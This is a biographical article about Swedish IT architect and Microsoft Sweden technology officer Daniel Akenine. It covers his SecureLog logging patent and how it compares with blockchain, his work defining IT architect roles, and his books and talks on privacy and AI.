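# Daniel Akenine: from software architect to national technology officer at Microsoft Sweden

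## What did Akenine study and build before he joined Microsoft?

Daniel Akenine (born 1974) is a Swedish engineering physicist, IT architect and author. In 2008 he became national technology officer at Microsoft Sweden, the company's representative there on technology and policy. He has since written books on AI.

Before he joined Microsoft, Akenine both wrote software and worked as an IT architect, deciding which software and computer systems an organisation needs, what each does and how they pass data to one another. At a stock exchange, for instance, an architect might decide what data passes between the program that matches buyers with sellers and the one that records trades, and what happens to a trade if either stops working. Akenine's best-documented product from those years is SecureLog, a method of storing computer log records that lets an auditor detect later tampering. In 2018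 two Swedish publications made a broader claim, describing him as a developer of the technology behind blockchain, the kind of shared ledger on which the digital currency Bitcoin runs.

### From Lund to the stock exchange

Akenine studied engineering physics, economics and law at Lund University in southern Sweden. The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) listed him with an MSc in engineering physics when it elected him a fellow in 2023. *LU alumni make the Tech50 list of the most influential people* (2022), a post on Lund University's alumni blog, names him as a former student. Only accounts of his career mention his studies in economics and law, and his year of graduation is not on record.

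After Lund he joined a research group at the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, and worked on mathematical models of the human brain. Such models describe the behaviour of nerve cells in equations, which researchers can run on a computer and compare with measurements. The evidence for the job is thin. DatacenterDynamics' *Daniel Akenine*, an undated speaker biography of a kind usually supplied by the speaker, calls him a former "brain researcher" at Karolinska but gives no project, publication or year. IVA's list gives a PhD for many of the other new fellows and an MSc for Akenine, so he probably left research without a doctorate.

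Later, while at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, he built and launched an anonymisation service for internet users. A website normally receives the network address of each visitor's computer. An anonymisation service fetches the page for the visitor, so the site receives only the service's address. The service's operator can still see who requested which page, so users have to trust the operator instead of the site. A Canadian company later bought Akenine's service. Accounts of his career rank it among the first of its kind, but they give no launch date to compare with those of other early services.

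The DatacenterDynamics biography next lists two jobs in finance, as a developer and architect at the Nasdaq OMX stock exchange and as lead architect of one of the largest credit management systems in Europe. Such systems track what customers owe, from the invoice through reminders to debt collection. The biography does not name the system's owner or give dates for either job. Akenine is usually said to have developed SecureLog while working at the exchange, which would put him there in or before 2004, the year of the first patent filing. The company was then called OMX and became Nasdaq OMX in 2008.

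### How SecureLog protects a log

A log is a computer's running list of events, such as who signed in or which order arrived, with the time of each. Auditors use it to reconstruct what happened, yet the administrator who runs the machine can usually edit it. Encrypting the log with a symmetric cipher does little good, because the same key encrypts and decrypts the data, and the machine must hold that key to write entries. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* points out that an intruder who takes over such a server also gets all the keys.

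Akenine set out his answer in a US patent application, *System and method for proving time and content of digital data*. Under its first claim, the system saves the content of each log entry with a "time-limited active key", then encrypts the two as one unit using "an encryption algorithm not possible for the encryptor to decrypt". It archives the encrypted unit as the record.

The active key works as a time stamp. In the SecureLog service, which went online in 2006, a separate party called the active key provider distributed these keys to subscribing systems. Each key contained the time and a secret, both encrypted, and was valid only for a period the provider set. A record containing a given key must therefore come from someone who held that key. Because the time comes from outside the machine, an administrator gains nothing by resetting its clock.

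SecureLog uses asymmetric encryption, in which a public key encrypts data and only the matching private key can decrypt it. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The logging system needs only the public key, so it can write records that it cannot read. A separate verifier holds the private key. The verifier opens a record, checks that the active key inside is genuine and that its period fits the time in the entry, and compares the content with whatever version of the log the organisation presents.

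Suppose a trader sells 500 shares at 10:15, when the active key is one valid from 10:00 to 11:00. The system encrypts the entry together with the key and archives the result. At 20:00 an administrator wants the log to show 5,000 shares. Changing the readable copy in the working database does not help, because the verifier opens the archived record and finds 500. The administrator cannot read the archived record, and an altered version will usually decrypt to gibberish with no valid active key in it. Some ciphers do let an attacker alter a chosen part of a message without reading it, and the first claim does not specify a cipher. The administrator can also encrypt a new, false entry for 5,000 shares, which takes only the public key. But the morning's active key has expired, so the verifier will find a trade from 10:15 bundled with a key from 20:00.

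An administrator could get around this last defence by copying the morning's key while it was valid and using it in the evening, since neither the first claim nor the abstract contains a rule for destroying old keys. They also don't tie each record to its neighbours, so someone could delete the 10:15 record and every remaining record would still pass the check.

The American cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, had dealt with both problems in the late 1990s. Their design relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short fingerprint and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The logging machine holds a secret key Aⱼ for entry number j. It uses the key to authenticate the entry, then replaces it with a new one and erases the old:

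Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ)

An intruder who finds the current key cannot compute the earlier ones, and so cannot forge earlier entries. Each entry also carries a value Y, which depends on the value before it:

Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, encrypted entry j, type of entry j)

If someone removes an entry from the middle, the values after it no longer match. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that once intruders control the machine, they can make it log whatever they like from then on. They also acknowledged that cryptography can reveal missing entries, but only hardware that cannot erase data, or a paper printout, can stop anyone from deleting them. SecureLog has the same limits.

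SecureLog's proposed uses included e-mail archives, transaction logs, and the telephone and internet traffic data that a 2006 EU directive required operators to keep. Accounts of SecureLog describe it as now used mainly in the financial sector, but they don't name a bank or an exchange that runs it.

### Patent or patent application

Patent records support the DatacenterDynamics biography, which says that Akenine holds "patent applications in Europe and the United States", over accounts that say he patented SecureLog. The European application, *Method and computer product for proving time and content of data records* (2006), was filed on 9 September 2004 and published on 15 March 2006. Its code, A1, marks a published application with a search report. A granted European patent is published again with the letter B, and the record shows no such publication. The US application was filed on 6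 September 2005 and published in March 2006, with 44 claims. Its number, 2006/0053294, is an application number, though it is easily mistaken for a patent number.

The European search report may help to explain why no grant followed. It lists earlier documents relevant to the invention and marks each with a letter. A US application by Timothy Collins and others, published in 2002, is marked X, which means the examiner thought it was enough on its own to call into question the novelty or inventiveness of at least one claim. Applicants often overcome such an objection by narrowing their claims. Six other documents are marked A, for general background. They include an application by Surety, a company that sold time-stamping services, and a 1996 paper on tamper-resistant cameras with Kelsey as its first author. The examiner had therefore found both of the older lines of research closest to SecureLog.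 One of those lines had also led to a US patent for a cryptographic audit log, Schneier and Kelsey's *Event auditing system*.

The US record also shows no registered transfer (assignment) of the application from the inventor to a company. An employer that considers an invention its own usually registers one. SecureLog therefore looks like Akenine's private project, even if he devised it while he worked at the exchange.

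### Was SecureLog an early blockchain?

In a 2018 headline, the Swedish technology newspaper Ny Teknik credited more than one Swede with building a blockchain long before Bitcoin. Another Swedish publication, Voister, used a headline that called Akenine the man who founded the blockchain.

It is reasonable to see some connection between SecureLog and Bitcoin's ledger, since both address the risk that whoever runs a database can quietly rewrite it. Both use public-key cryptography and time stamps, and both leave evidence when someone tampers with an old record. Akenine filed his application four years before Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, described the currency in 2008. SecureLog counts as a blockchain if the term means any archive of financial records that its own administrator cannot secretly alter.

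The word has a narrower meaning, however, and the "chain" in it refers to something specific. The idea goes back to two researchers at Bell Communications Research in the United States, Haber and Stornetta, in *Digital document time-stamping with catenate certificate*, who wanted to prove when a document came into existence without having to trust the office that stamps it. Their method, linked time-stamping, starts with the author of a document, who computes its hash and sends only this fingerprint to a time-stamping agency. The agency makes out a receipt. In the patent's worked example the receipt has the number 1328, the time 19:46:28 Greenwich Mean Time on 6 March 1991, the author's identity number and the fingerprint. The agency then joins the receipt to the certificate value it computed for the previous customer, and hashes the two together:

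C₁₃₂₈ = hash(C₁₃₂₇, receipt 1328)

The agency returns the result to the author as part of a certificate and also uses it to calculate receipt 1329. Anyone can check a certificate later by repeating the calculation with the document and the preceding value from the agency's records. Changing a single letter of the document gives a different result. The agency cannot insert a backdated receipt, because that would change every later value, and customers already hold certificates with the old ones.

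The first claim of *Digital document time-stamping with catenate certificate* requires the value for each document to include the value for the document "immediately prior in said series". In the first claim of Akenine's patent document, a record consists only of its own content and the active key. SecureLog's evidence of time comes from a party that issues keys, while Haber and Stornetta's comes from the order of the records. Time-limited keys already had a precedent. In 1997 Michael Doyle of the US company Eolas invented transient-key cryptography, in which each pair of keys belongs to a short interval of time.

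According to a history of Bitcoin's components in the computing magazine ACM Queue, Nakamoto borrowed the ledger's data structure, with minimal changes, from papers that Haber and Stornetta wrote between 1990 and 1997. Bitcoin records transactions instead of documents and groups them into blocks, each of which contains the hash of the previous block.

A chain also needs a rule for who may add to it. If thousands of computers keep copies of the ledger and no one is in charge, two of them may add different blocks at the same moment, and the copies diverge. Bitcoin addresses this with proof of work. Computers called miners compete to find an input whose hash begins with a set number of zeros, which they can do only by trial and error. Finding a hash that starts with ten binary zeros takes about a thousand attempts on average, and Bitcoin's puzzles are far harder. The winner adds the next block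 and receives new bitcoins as a reward. Anyone who wants to rewrite an old transaction has to redo the work for its block and all later ones faster than the rest of the network adds new blocks, which in practice takes more than half of the miners' total computing power. According to the article, Nakamoto's originality lies in how these older parts fit together.

SecureLog has nothing comparable. One party issues the active keys and another holds the private key, and the people who rely on the log have to trust both. The preface to *Blockchain*, a 2016 report by Bauman, Lindblom and Olsson for the Swedish Entrepreneurship Forum, describes the technology as a way for parties anywhere to exchange information and value without intermediaries or central actors. By that description, SecureLog belongs to the older family of systems that depend on a trusted third party, as does Haber and Stornetta's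 agency to a lesser degree. This is hardly a defect for a stock exchange, which must trust its regulator and auditors anyway, and a competition among miners would only add cost.

Nakamoto's paper introducing Bitcoin has eight references, which include work by Haber and Stornetta but nothing by Akenine. The ACM Queue article lists Surety, from the mid-1990s, and Guardtime, from 2007, as businesses that used the linked structure before Bitcoin. There is no evidence that SecureLog influenced Bitcoin or any later logging system, and the 2018 headlines were therefore exaggerated. The patent filings place Akenine among several people who worked on tamper-evident records before Bitcoin, but his design, at least in its first claim, lacked the link between records that gives blockchain its name.

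## What has he done at Microsoft Sweden and for the architects' profession?

Akenine joined Microsoft in 2004, according to the author's note to his *A Study of Architect Roles by IASA Sweden*, an article in Microsoft's own Architecture Journal. The note also lists chief information officer, the head of an organisation's internal IT, among his earlier posts. He filed his first patent application for SecureLog in 2004 too, and the service went online in 2006, so he must have launched it while working for Microsoft.

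Akenine's first known title at Microsoft Sweden was architect evangelist. Evangelists at software companies give talks, write articles and demonstrate new tools to encourage people outside the company to build on its products. Akenine's audience was other IT architects. In 2008 Microsoft Sweden made him its national technology officer.

That year the trade newspaper Computer Sweden also ranked him among the country's ten best developers and architects. These were probably the top ten of a list of 75 that its publisher, IDG, put out in the spring. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer behind the data-transfer tool curl, made fun of that list in a blog post, *Swedish Top Developers?* (2008). He assumed that IDG had collected names from various people, and asked how anyone could compare candidates suggested by different people. He also thought it odd to rank project managers, theorists and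 operating-system programmers together. Stenberg did not mention Akenine, and admitted that he might just be jealous, but his objection is a good one for a list that mixes architects with programmers. The ranking suggests that Akenine was well known in Swedish IT by 2008, though it is weak evidence of how good he was.

### What a national technology officer does

A national technology officer at Microsoft works in one country and deals mainly with people outside the company, whereas a software company's chief technology officer usually decides which technologies go into the products and leads the engineers who build them. UNEP-CCC's *Ole Kjeldsen*, a biography on the website of a UN-backed climate centre in Copenhagen, describes the national post at Microsoft Denmark. Kjeldsen's task was to give Microsoft a leading part in debates on technology policy and to present its technology "to influence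 Government adoption of Microsoft services & devices". He met politicians, officials and industry associations, and worked closely with the company's legal and government affairs staff.

If a Swedish region is considering moving its patient records to Microsoft's cloud (computers that Microsoft runs and rents out), a national technology officer can explain to the region's politicians where the records would be stored, how the encryption works and which laws apply. He does not design the encryption, and Microsoft earns money if the region moves its records.

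Akenine's biographies describe the job in loftier terms. According to the one at DatacenterDynamics, he works on "the long term impact of technology on social and economic development". The Danish description is more informative because it includes the commercial purpose. The Swedish post is presumably similar, although no equally detailed description of it is available.

Akenine's Swedish titles add some confusion. A 2008 IDG headline, in English translation, announced him as Microsoft's new CTO. In his own slides, he gives his title as "Teknik och säkerhetschef" (head of technology and security) in *Molnet* and "Teknikchef" (head of technology) in *AI, kvantdatorer och teknikförstärkta människor*. Microsoft itself uses the grander "chief technology officer" for similar work. Its *Rasmus Knappe* introduces a chief technology officer at Microsoft Denmark whose job is to help customers get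 more out of the company's platforms and protect themselves against cyberattacks. None of these titles implies that the holder develops products.

Akenine has kept the post for a long time. He spoke as national technology officer at an event on 25 January 2023, according to Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech talk* (2023). The most recent source, *AI, Resilience, and the Next Phase of Digitalization*, gives him the same title. It is a podcast page from the Swedish consultancy HiQ and was online by October 2025. It is unclear whether he still held the post in late 2026.

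### Promising and proving

*Molnet* ("The cloud"), a talk by Akenine, is a good example of what the job involves. He probably gave it between April and October 2015. The slides are undated, but they link to a Microsoft announcement from that April and treat a data agreement called Safe Harbor as valid. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the agreement that October.

He began with customers' common questions about whether the cloud was secure, where their data was, and whether they could inspect Microsoft's data centres. His short answer was that a supplier must first make promises and then prove that it keeps them. It should follow a recognised security standard, let outside auditors check that it does, and show customers the result.

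The legal part was harder. Under the data protection law of the time, a customer who stored personal data in Microsoft's cloud remained responsible for it, and Microsoft handled it on the customer's behalf. The customer signed an agreement with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, and the data centres were in the EU. But data could still leave the EU, or people outside could access it, and the law allowed transfers only to places with adequate protection. Akenine presented two ways to meet this requirement. One was Safe Harbor, under which American companies certified that they followed seven privacy principles. The other was a set of standard contract clauses that the EU had approved in advance. Having both proved useful because the clauses remained valid after the October judgment.

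He also presented a new standard, ISO 27018, from the International Organization for Standardization. As he summarised it, a cloud supplier may not use customers' data for advertising unless they expressly agree. The supplier must be open about where the data is, give customers control over how it is used, and tell them and the regulators about any breach. Independent auditors check whether the supplier complies.

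Akenine knew such standards from the inside, as a member of ISO's international expert group on cloud computing. His biographies often mention this but do not name a standard he helped write, so his own contribution is hard to judge. He was also on the steering groups of two industry networks, Cloud Sweden and EuroCloud, and on a government council for security and privacy in smart electricity grids. Suppliers commonly send experts to standards groups because they know the technology, but this meant that Akenine belonged to a body that sets cloud standards while telling customers that such standards were a reason to trust his employer. The independent audit therefore matters more than the supplier's own assurance.

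Lists of his books include one on the same subject, *Migrating to the Cloud* (2013), from the German publisher MITP. Tobias Höllwarth is the named author of the German edition, *Cloud Migration* (2012), so Akenine was probably a contributor.

### Who controls a Swedish data centre?

In 2023 Akenine spoke at Swetugg, a Stockholm conference for software developers, with Asbjörn Ejsing, who led Microsoft's data centre work in Sweden. Swetugg's *Azure Sweden and Microsoft cloud for sovereignty* outlines the talk. The speakers started from the idea that data centres have become critical infrastructure and asked whether Sweden was ready for the threats that follow. They then discussed Microsoft's Swedish data centres, their resilience and digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own data and systems, and presented a product called Microsoft Cloud for Sovereignty.

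Storing data in Sweden gives a country only part of that control. It shortens the route between Swedish users and their data and puts the data centers under Swedish law, but the company that runs them is still American. The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, lets American authorities order a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. Section 702 of FISA, another US law, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from US providers.

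*Mitigating the risk of US surveillance for public sector services* describes a deadlock in which Swedish authorities could not readily move their work to American cloud services, because American police might obtain sensitive data about Swedish citizens without a Swedish court reviewing the request. Swedish law forbids that.

Microsoft has since added safeguards, as Computing's *Microsoft has announced new 'sovereign cloud' services* reported in 2025. Only Microsoft staff who live in Europe control remote access to the European systems, and customers can keep the encryption keys themselves. If Microsoft has no key, it can hand over only unreadable data. This works well for storage, but many services have to decrypt data to search or edit it, which exposes the data while it is in use. Computing also pointed out that Microsoft remains subject to both US laws, whatever safeguards it adds.

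The Swedish government's cloud policy, *En molnpolicy för Sverige för ökad säkerhet, effektivitet och innovation*, warns of dependence on suppliers, customer lock-in, and high prices where competition is weak. The government wants more digital sovereignty for Sweden and Europe, but also wants to keep the benefits of working with global companies.

Akenine spoke on this question as an employee of one of the suppliers concerned. That doesn't make his technical explanations wrong, and he had himself raised the awkward issue of disclosing data to authorities in 2015, when he chose it as one of two legal issues to concentrate on. But an audience deciding whether to depend on Microsoft at all needs to hear from someone else too. The published criticism concerns Microsoft and other American suppliers. No known criticism on this subject names Akenine, and he has made no known reply to the critics.

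### Four roles instead of fifty

Akenine's work for other architects began while he was an evangelist, when he co-founded the Swedish IT architects' organisation in 2007. It is the Swedish chapter of Iasa, an international association based in Texas. He was the chapter's president when he wrote *A Study of Architect Roles by IASA Sweden*, and its chairman in 2015. He still used the title of chairman on slides from his time on the government's Digitalisation Council, which he joined in 2019, but he has since left the post.

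The article starts from the claim that software is getting easier to make but also more complex, because people keep expecting more of it. Akenine borrows a distinction from the American computer scientist Fred Brooks. Some complexity belongs to the problem itself, as when a payroll program has to follow complicated tax rules. The rest comes from choices people make while building the system, such as how easy it should be to change later. An architect has to understand the first kind and keep the second under control.

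He also argues that architects save money. Running existing systems often takes 70 to 80 per cent of an IT budget, and rushed projects make choices that raise the cost for years. The argument is plausible, but the article does not compare organisations with and without architects, and its author led an association of architects.

A more basic problem for the profession was that nobody agreed on what an architect was. Iasa found more than 50 different roles, and the link between a person's title and what they produced could vary from one organisation to another. This made it hard for architects to find suitable training or plan a career, and presumably for employers to know whom they were hiring.

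In June 2007 Iasa Sweden set up a committee of architects from different industries. They decided not to argue about titles at first. Instead they listed what architects actually deliver, such as strategies, process maps and data models, because this turned out to be much the same everywhere. They agreed on about 40 such items and sorted them into three levels. The top level held strategies and rules for the whole organisation, the middle level described how IT supports the way the business works, and the bottom level held technical designs. After six months of workshops and reviews, the committee recommended four roles:

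- An **enterprise architect** looks after the overall IT strategy, much as a city planner looks after a city.
- A **business architect** knows in detail how the organisation works, and describes what it needs from its systems.
- A **solution architect** designs a new solution and reuses existing systems where possible.
- A **software architect** designs the structure of the program itself.

For example, a bank might want to let customers apply for loans on their phones. The enterprise architect might have a rule that every system gets its customer data from one central register. The business architect maps the steps from application to payment and finds that two departments check the same income details. The solution architect connects the new service to the register and to the bank's existing credit check, so that nobody builds a second one. The software architect decides how to divide the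 app's code into parts, and whether speed matters more than ease of testing. In a small project, one person might do several of these jobs. According to the article, the roles overlap, and a small or isolated project may not need a solution architect.

Two experienced architects commented on the proposal in the same article, and neither fully accepted the boundaries. Sten Sundblad, of the firm Sundblad & Sundblad, supported the effort but preferred the term "software architecture" for what Iasa called solution architecture. He was more concerned about getting business and software architects to work together, and about persuading programmers who work in short, flexible steps that they still need an architecture. Pontus Gagge, an enterprise architect at the engineering company Sandvik, thought that software architects should in the long run take on the solution architect's aims as well. He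 also said that a role is a "hat, not a head", meaning that the same person can take on different roles at different times.

Gagge's point seems right, and it makes the scheme easier to defend. The four roles are most useful as a list of work somebody has to do, and less convincing as four separate professions.

### The book and the teaching

*Boken om IT-arkitektur* ("The Book on IT Architecture", 2014), for which Akenine was the main editor, follows the same division, covering enterprise, business, solution and software architecture in turn. It also covers what an architect should know, including personal skills, and adds practical advice to the committee's short descriptions of the roles. About 30 experts, architects and organisations in Sweden contributed, according to Bokus' *Eva Kammerfors*, a bookseller's page on another of the people behind the book.

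Akenine, Dahlberg and colleagues then published an English counterpart, *Fundamentals of IT Architecture* (2021). It keeps the four areas and includes security, AI and DevOps, in which the same team develops and runs a system. It is advertised as "the bestseller in IT architecture", without sales figures.

Akenine also taught digitalisation at the Royal Institute of Technology. In 2015 he was a board member of the Swedish Computer Society, an association for people who work in IT. The undated DatacenterDynamics biography lists him as the society's vice chairman.

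### A fellowship and a ranking

On 20 May 2015 Iasa made Akenine a fellow at a ceremony in Stockholm's Vasa Museum, in front of 50 invited architects. The board's vote was unanimous. Iasa (2015) described the fellowship as recognition for the world's most significant contributions to the profession and said there were 14 fellows, including Grady Booch, chief scientist for software engineering at IBM, and Len Bass of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States.

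Paul Preiss, Iasa's chairman and chief executive, said the reasons were that Akenine had been active in the architects' community for almost a decade and had played a key part in the recommended roles and the book. Preiss said architects in Sweden and in international organisations used both as a foundation for their work, but gave no numbers.

The award is a real distinction, held by a small group that includes some famous people. It came from Iasa, whose Swedish chapter Akenine chaired, and was partly for work the chapter had produced. Professional associations often honour their most active members, and Iasa mentioned his position in its announcement. But the award is better evidence of his service to the profession than of how an independent jury would compare him with other architects.

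Swetugg's 2023 speaker biography says that in 2015 he became a fellow and was "ranked as one of the top IT-architects worldwide". The same words appear in publicity for his English book at the Danish bookseller Tales. Iasa's announcement contains no ranking, and neither text says who ranked him. The phrase is most likely a loose description of the fellowship. The book's publicity at Bokus mentions only the fellowship.

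## How did he become a public voice and author on AI?

Akenine wrote his books on cloud computing and IT architecture for people who buy or build computer systems. From 2013 he also addressed ordinary users. He started with privacy and later wrote a thriller about what someone could do with an internet company's data. By 2018 he was publishing on AI.

### Will privacy become a class issue?

On 7 November 2013 Akenine spoke at a seminar on privacy at Engelsberg Manor, north-west of Stockholm. The Ax:son Johnson Foundation, which arranges seminars on politics, history and culture, had invited him as Microsoft's national technology officer. Five months earlier Edward Snowden had begun to reveal how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies, including Microsoft. The other speakers included Sweden's Chancellor of Justice, Anna Skarhed, and Jon Karlung, head of the internet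 provider Bahnhof. Olle Abrahamsson, a legal counsel at the Ministry of Justice, used the title of his talk to say that the privacy debate was about the wrong things.

Akenine's title was "Kommer integritet att bli en klassfråga?" ("Will privacy become a class issue?"). His answer is not on record, but one possible reason for the question is that many online services are free because companies earn money from data about their users. If a company also sold a version without tracking, people with money could buy privacy and everyone else would still be tracked, whereas a law that limits tracking protects both groups. Even people who paid would not have complete privacy, since their friends could still upload photographs and address books that include them.

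In 2014 the foundation published *Integritet* (here meaning "personal privacy"), an anthology edited by Kurt Almqvist and PJ Anders Linder. Dick Harrison, in *Kapitalism, individ och integritet* (2014), contributed eight pages on the history of the subject, which he had also spoken about at the seminar. Akenine's contribution probably also began as a talk. He was one of several contributors, but lists of his works give the anthology as "Integrity", which makes it look like his own book about honesty.

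### A thriller about data

His first novel, *11 gram sanning* ("11 Grams of Truth"), came out the same year. It begins with a man's apparent suicide at a centre in Järna, south of Stockholm, that belongs to the anthroposophists, a spiritual movement. His son, Elias, does not know what could have driven him to it. Across the Atlantic, Simian Zegrad is planning a series of events that will change how humanity sees the world. He has all the personal information that people reveal, knowingly or not, to FAACTS, the world's leading internet company. He combines it with psychology and machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data, and tries to steer society towards a future he has chosen.

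The scheme depends on prediction. Someone who knows enough about a person can guess how they will react to news, and can then pick the news that produces the desired reaction. Whoever controls the service that carries most people's messages can do this to millions at once. The plot exaggerates how far this could go. Predictions about individuals are often wrong, and in a long plan each error disrupts the later steps, so it is much easier to shift a crowd's mood for a week than to bring about a particular future.

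Daniel Wertheim, a software developer, reviewed the novel on his blog in *Some thoughts about the book*. He took its theme to be the power of people who hold large amounts of varied data and know how to use it. He also noticed constant reminders that anyone who uses webmail or online storage puts their data in other people's hands, and that the weakest link in security is usually a human. He already knew this and expected readers new to IT to get more from the book. Wertheim admitted he was not a skilled reviewer, but he liked the novel enough to ask Akenine for a sequel.

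Microsoft sells webmail and online storage, so the warning applies to Akenine's employer too. His publisher, Hoi, used the connection, announcing in a press release headline that Microsoft's security chief had written a book about the surveillance society. The novel does not commit Microsoft to anything, but Akenine's job helped Hoi market it as an insider's work.

The newspaper Aftonbladet named him one of three new authors not to miss in 2014. According to the publisher's summary, the American rights were sold before the first Swedish edition went to print, though this does not show that an American edition followed.

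### Two collections of essays

Akenine's next book for general readers was *Människor och AI* ("Humans and AI"), a nonfiction collection of essays on what AI could mean for everyone (Akenine and Stier, 2018). He compiled it with the sociologist Jonas Stier, and the other writers were lawyers, architects, technologists, researchers and futurists. The 138-page paperback came out on 29 October 2018 through Books on Demand, a company that prints copies to order and that many authors use to self-publish. Akenine and Stier therefore probably didn't have to convince an outside publisher that the book was worth printing.

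The sequel, *Människor och AI – fem år senare* ("Humans and AI – Five Years Later", 2023), has nine authors: Akenine, Stier, Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg, Fredrik Sandberg, Michael Björn, Victor Bernhardtz, Nadja Friborg, Mats Koraeus and Nicklas Berild Lundblad. The publicity lists essays by lawyers, sociologists, technologists, researchers and analysts, but no longer mentions architects.

Its first question is what happens if someone builds a machine that correctly predicts the future. A forecast about people can stay correct after publication only if it accounts for how they will respond to it. For example, if the machine announces that a bank will fail on Friday, customers will withdraw their money on Thursday and the bank will fail early. If it announces a traffic jam, drivers will take another road and the jam will never form.

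The book also discusses insurance, which accurate prediction would damage. A thousand households pay for fire insurance because none of them knows whose house will burn. If an insurer knew, it would refuse to cover that household or charge it the price of a new house, and the other 999 would have no reason to pay.

The publicity also raises the questions of whether people now understand better how to control the development of AI, whether an AI that can think for itself is any closer, whether intelligence services will come to rely on AI, and whether the reader's next boss might be an algorithm. The last question is followed by "Wouldn't that be nice?" Some delivery apps already do part of a manager's job by assigning orders and rating couriers. A courier may prefer the app to a boss who has favourites, but may change their mind if it cuts their shifts and they have nobody to ask why.

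The published descriptions of the two collections do not match authors with subjects, so they do not show which essay Akenine wrote in either book, and none of the arguments can safely be attributed to him. The predicting machine sounds like something from his novel, but a lawyer or an analyst could just as well have chosen it.

The change between the books is clearer in their subjects than in any conclusions. The publicity for the first describes in general terms what AI may mean "for us all", while the publicity for the second lists bosses, spies, insurance and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). The metaverse has dated faster than the question about algorithmic bosses. The second book's publicity presents these subjects in the context of five years that had brought a pandemic, another war in Europe and very fast digital development. It does not mention chatbots, although OpenAI had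 released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### A good future and a bad one

Akenine's own views are clearer in the slides for *AI, kvantdatorer och teknikförstärkta människor* ("AI, quantum computers and technologically enhanced humans"), a talk he gave while on the Digitalisation Council. In them, he set out two possible futures.

In the bad scenario, people use AI to maximise profit and productivity and ignore its effects on privacy and on the gaps between groups in society. Unsuitable data makes AI services work worse for some people than for others. Armies use AI weapons to kill as many people as possible, and they turn to these weapons more quickly because they are cheap. AI is a "black box", so nobody can explain or challenge its results, and nobody has to answer for them.

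In the good one, AI gives people more freedom and more time for things they never get round to. It does not discriminate by sex, class, sexual orientation, age, religion or ethnicity. People can understand how algorithms reach decisions and when they tend to go wrong, and everyone from developer to user has a clear responsibility for the results.

A bank that uses AI to decide on loans could end up in either future. Suppose the program learns from old decisions in which staff turned down most applicants from one suburb. It will probably keep rejecting applicants from there, and if the bank cannot explain a refusal, the applicant has no stated reason to challenge. The bank may blame the supplier, who may blame the data. In Akenine's good future, the bank knows which factors decided the case and where the program is unreliable, and a named person has to correct mistakes.

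The slides do not explain how the good future would deal with the weapons in the bad one. They also offer little guidance on what anyone should do, with no proposal for a law, an authority or a technical standard that would lead to one future rather than the other. They are a fair summary of what people worried about, and notably, a Microsoft employee put the pursuit of profit first on the list of dangers.

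He also predicted that algorithms that give advice would come to govern people's decisions about health, money and relationships. People would grow together with digital technology through smart glasses, contact lenses or brain implants, and gene editing combined with a better understanding of how cells age might let them live twice as long. He wrote that none of this had to be very far off. The prediction about advice is the most interesting, because a user who always follows an algorithm's advice has in practice given the decision away, even if the algorithm only advises.

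Another slide showed a World Economic Forum list of changes expected by 2025, with the share of respondents who expected each. About 78 per cent expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of the cars on American roads, which has not happened. Some 75 per cent expected AI to carry out 30 per cent of company audits, and 45 per cent expected an AI to sit on a company's board.

Akenine then asked in what way humans are smarter than machines. He answered that humans can turn what they see and experience into a rich understanding of the world and apply it to problems. He did not think their advantage lay in remembering facts or spotting statistical patterns. This distinction has become harder to defend, because language models learn from statistical patterns in text and now solve many problems that are new to them. Akenine could still reply that a model's knowledge of the world comes from text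 and not from experience, but that argument is about how the model got its knowledge and no longer about what it can do with it.

According to the slides, he also co-founded addAI, an initiative to explore what happens when people add AI to fields such as law, medicine, economics and transport. Its premise is that automation, which used to replace physical work, now replaces mental work.

In April 2021 the national AI centre AI Sweden appointed him to its new AI Ethics Lab. The 11 members came from companies including Google, from universities and public bodies, and from the charity Save the Children. AI Sweden (2021) wanted to turn abstract guidelines into practice, and gave the example of programs that detect skin cancer. If developers train them on pictures of fair skin, the programs may be less accurate for dark-skinned patients. This is a case of the unsuitable data that Akenine's slides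 described as a danger, and one that developers can test for and correct. The lab was to run as a pilot during 2021 and build a library of such cases. Akenine's own contribution is not known.

### Speaking for Microsoft

Akenine's work as an author cannot always be separated from his role as a Microsoft representative. On 25 January 2023 he spoke at the Stockholm School of Economics under his Microsoft title, but the subject could have come from one of his books. According to the school, which published his questions but not his answers, the talk "Do we want the future we are inventing?" covered how algorithms, AI and automation can change the future, where the limits are, and whether there are moral considerations.

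His statements at business events are more practical. On 27 June 2023 he joined a panel held by the consulting firm PwC during Almedalen Week, the annual gathering of Swedish politicians, companies and lobbyists on the island of Gotland. According to the summary in Digital Futures' *AI has great potential* (2023), Akenine said that many organisations know well what they need to improve but lack the insight to see how AI could help. This is plausible, but it also suits a company that sells AI, because it implies that customers should learn more about the product. An organisation can also understand AI well and decide that a simpler program or a better routine would do the job.

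PwC had its own survey to discuss, in which eight out of ten respondents in Sweden believed that AI could have a negative effect on society. Evelina Anttila of the investment company Wellstreet, another panellist who had also been appointed to the AI Ethics Lab, welcomed the EU's coming AI Act. The summary does not include Akenine's opinion of the law.

He gave his fullest known statement on AI policy in an interview, *Opportunities are everywhere*, after Microsoft held a conference in Sweden called "AI in the National Interest". The interviewer was Ebba Berg Gorgén, a consultant at the firm New Republic. The interview is undated, but it introduces him as a member of IVA, so it took place after his election in 2023. He saw three uses for AI: automating work that people already do; doing things they are bad at, such as processing large amounts of data; and controlling physical systems such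 as transport, energy and, in the future, robots.

Asked what a Swedish "AI miracle" would require, Akenine said it depends on whom you ask. Start-ups need capital, data and expertise. Large companies need internal control over how they use AI. The public sector may need a way to pay for AI systems that several bodies share. He added that Sweden is traditionally built to be a decentralised society, which is perhaps not the best arrangement for innovation and AI, and that "more centralised control may be needed".

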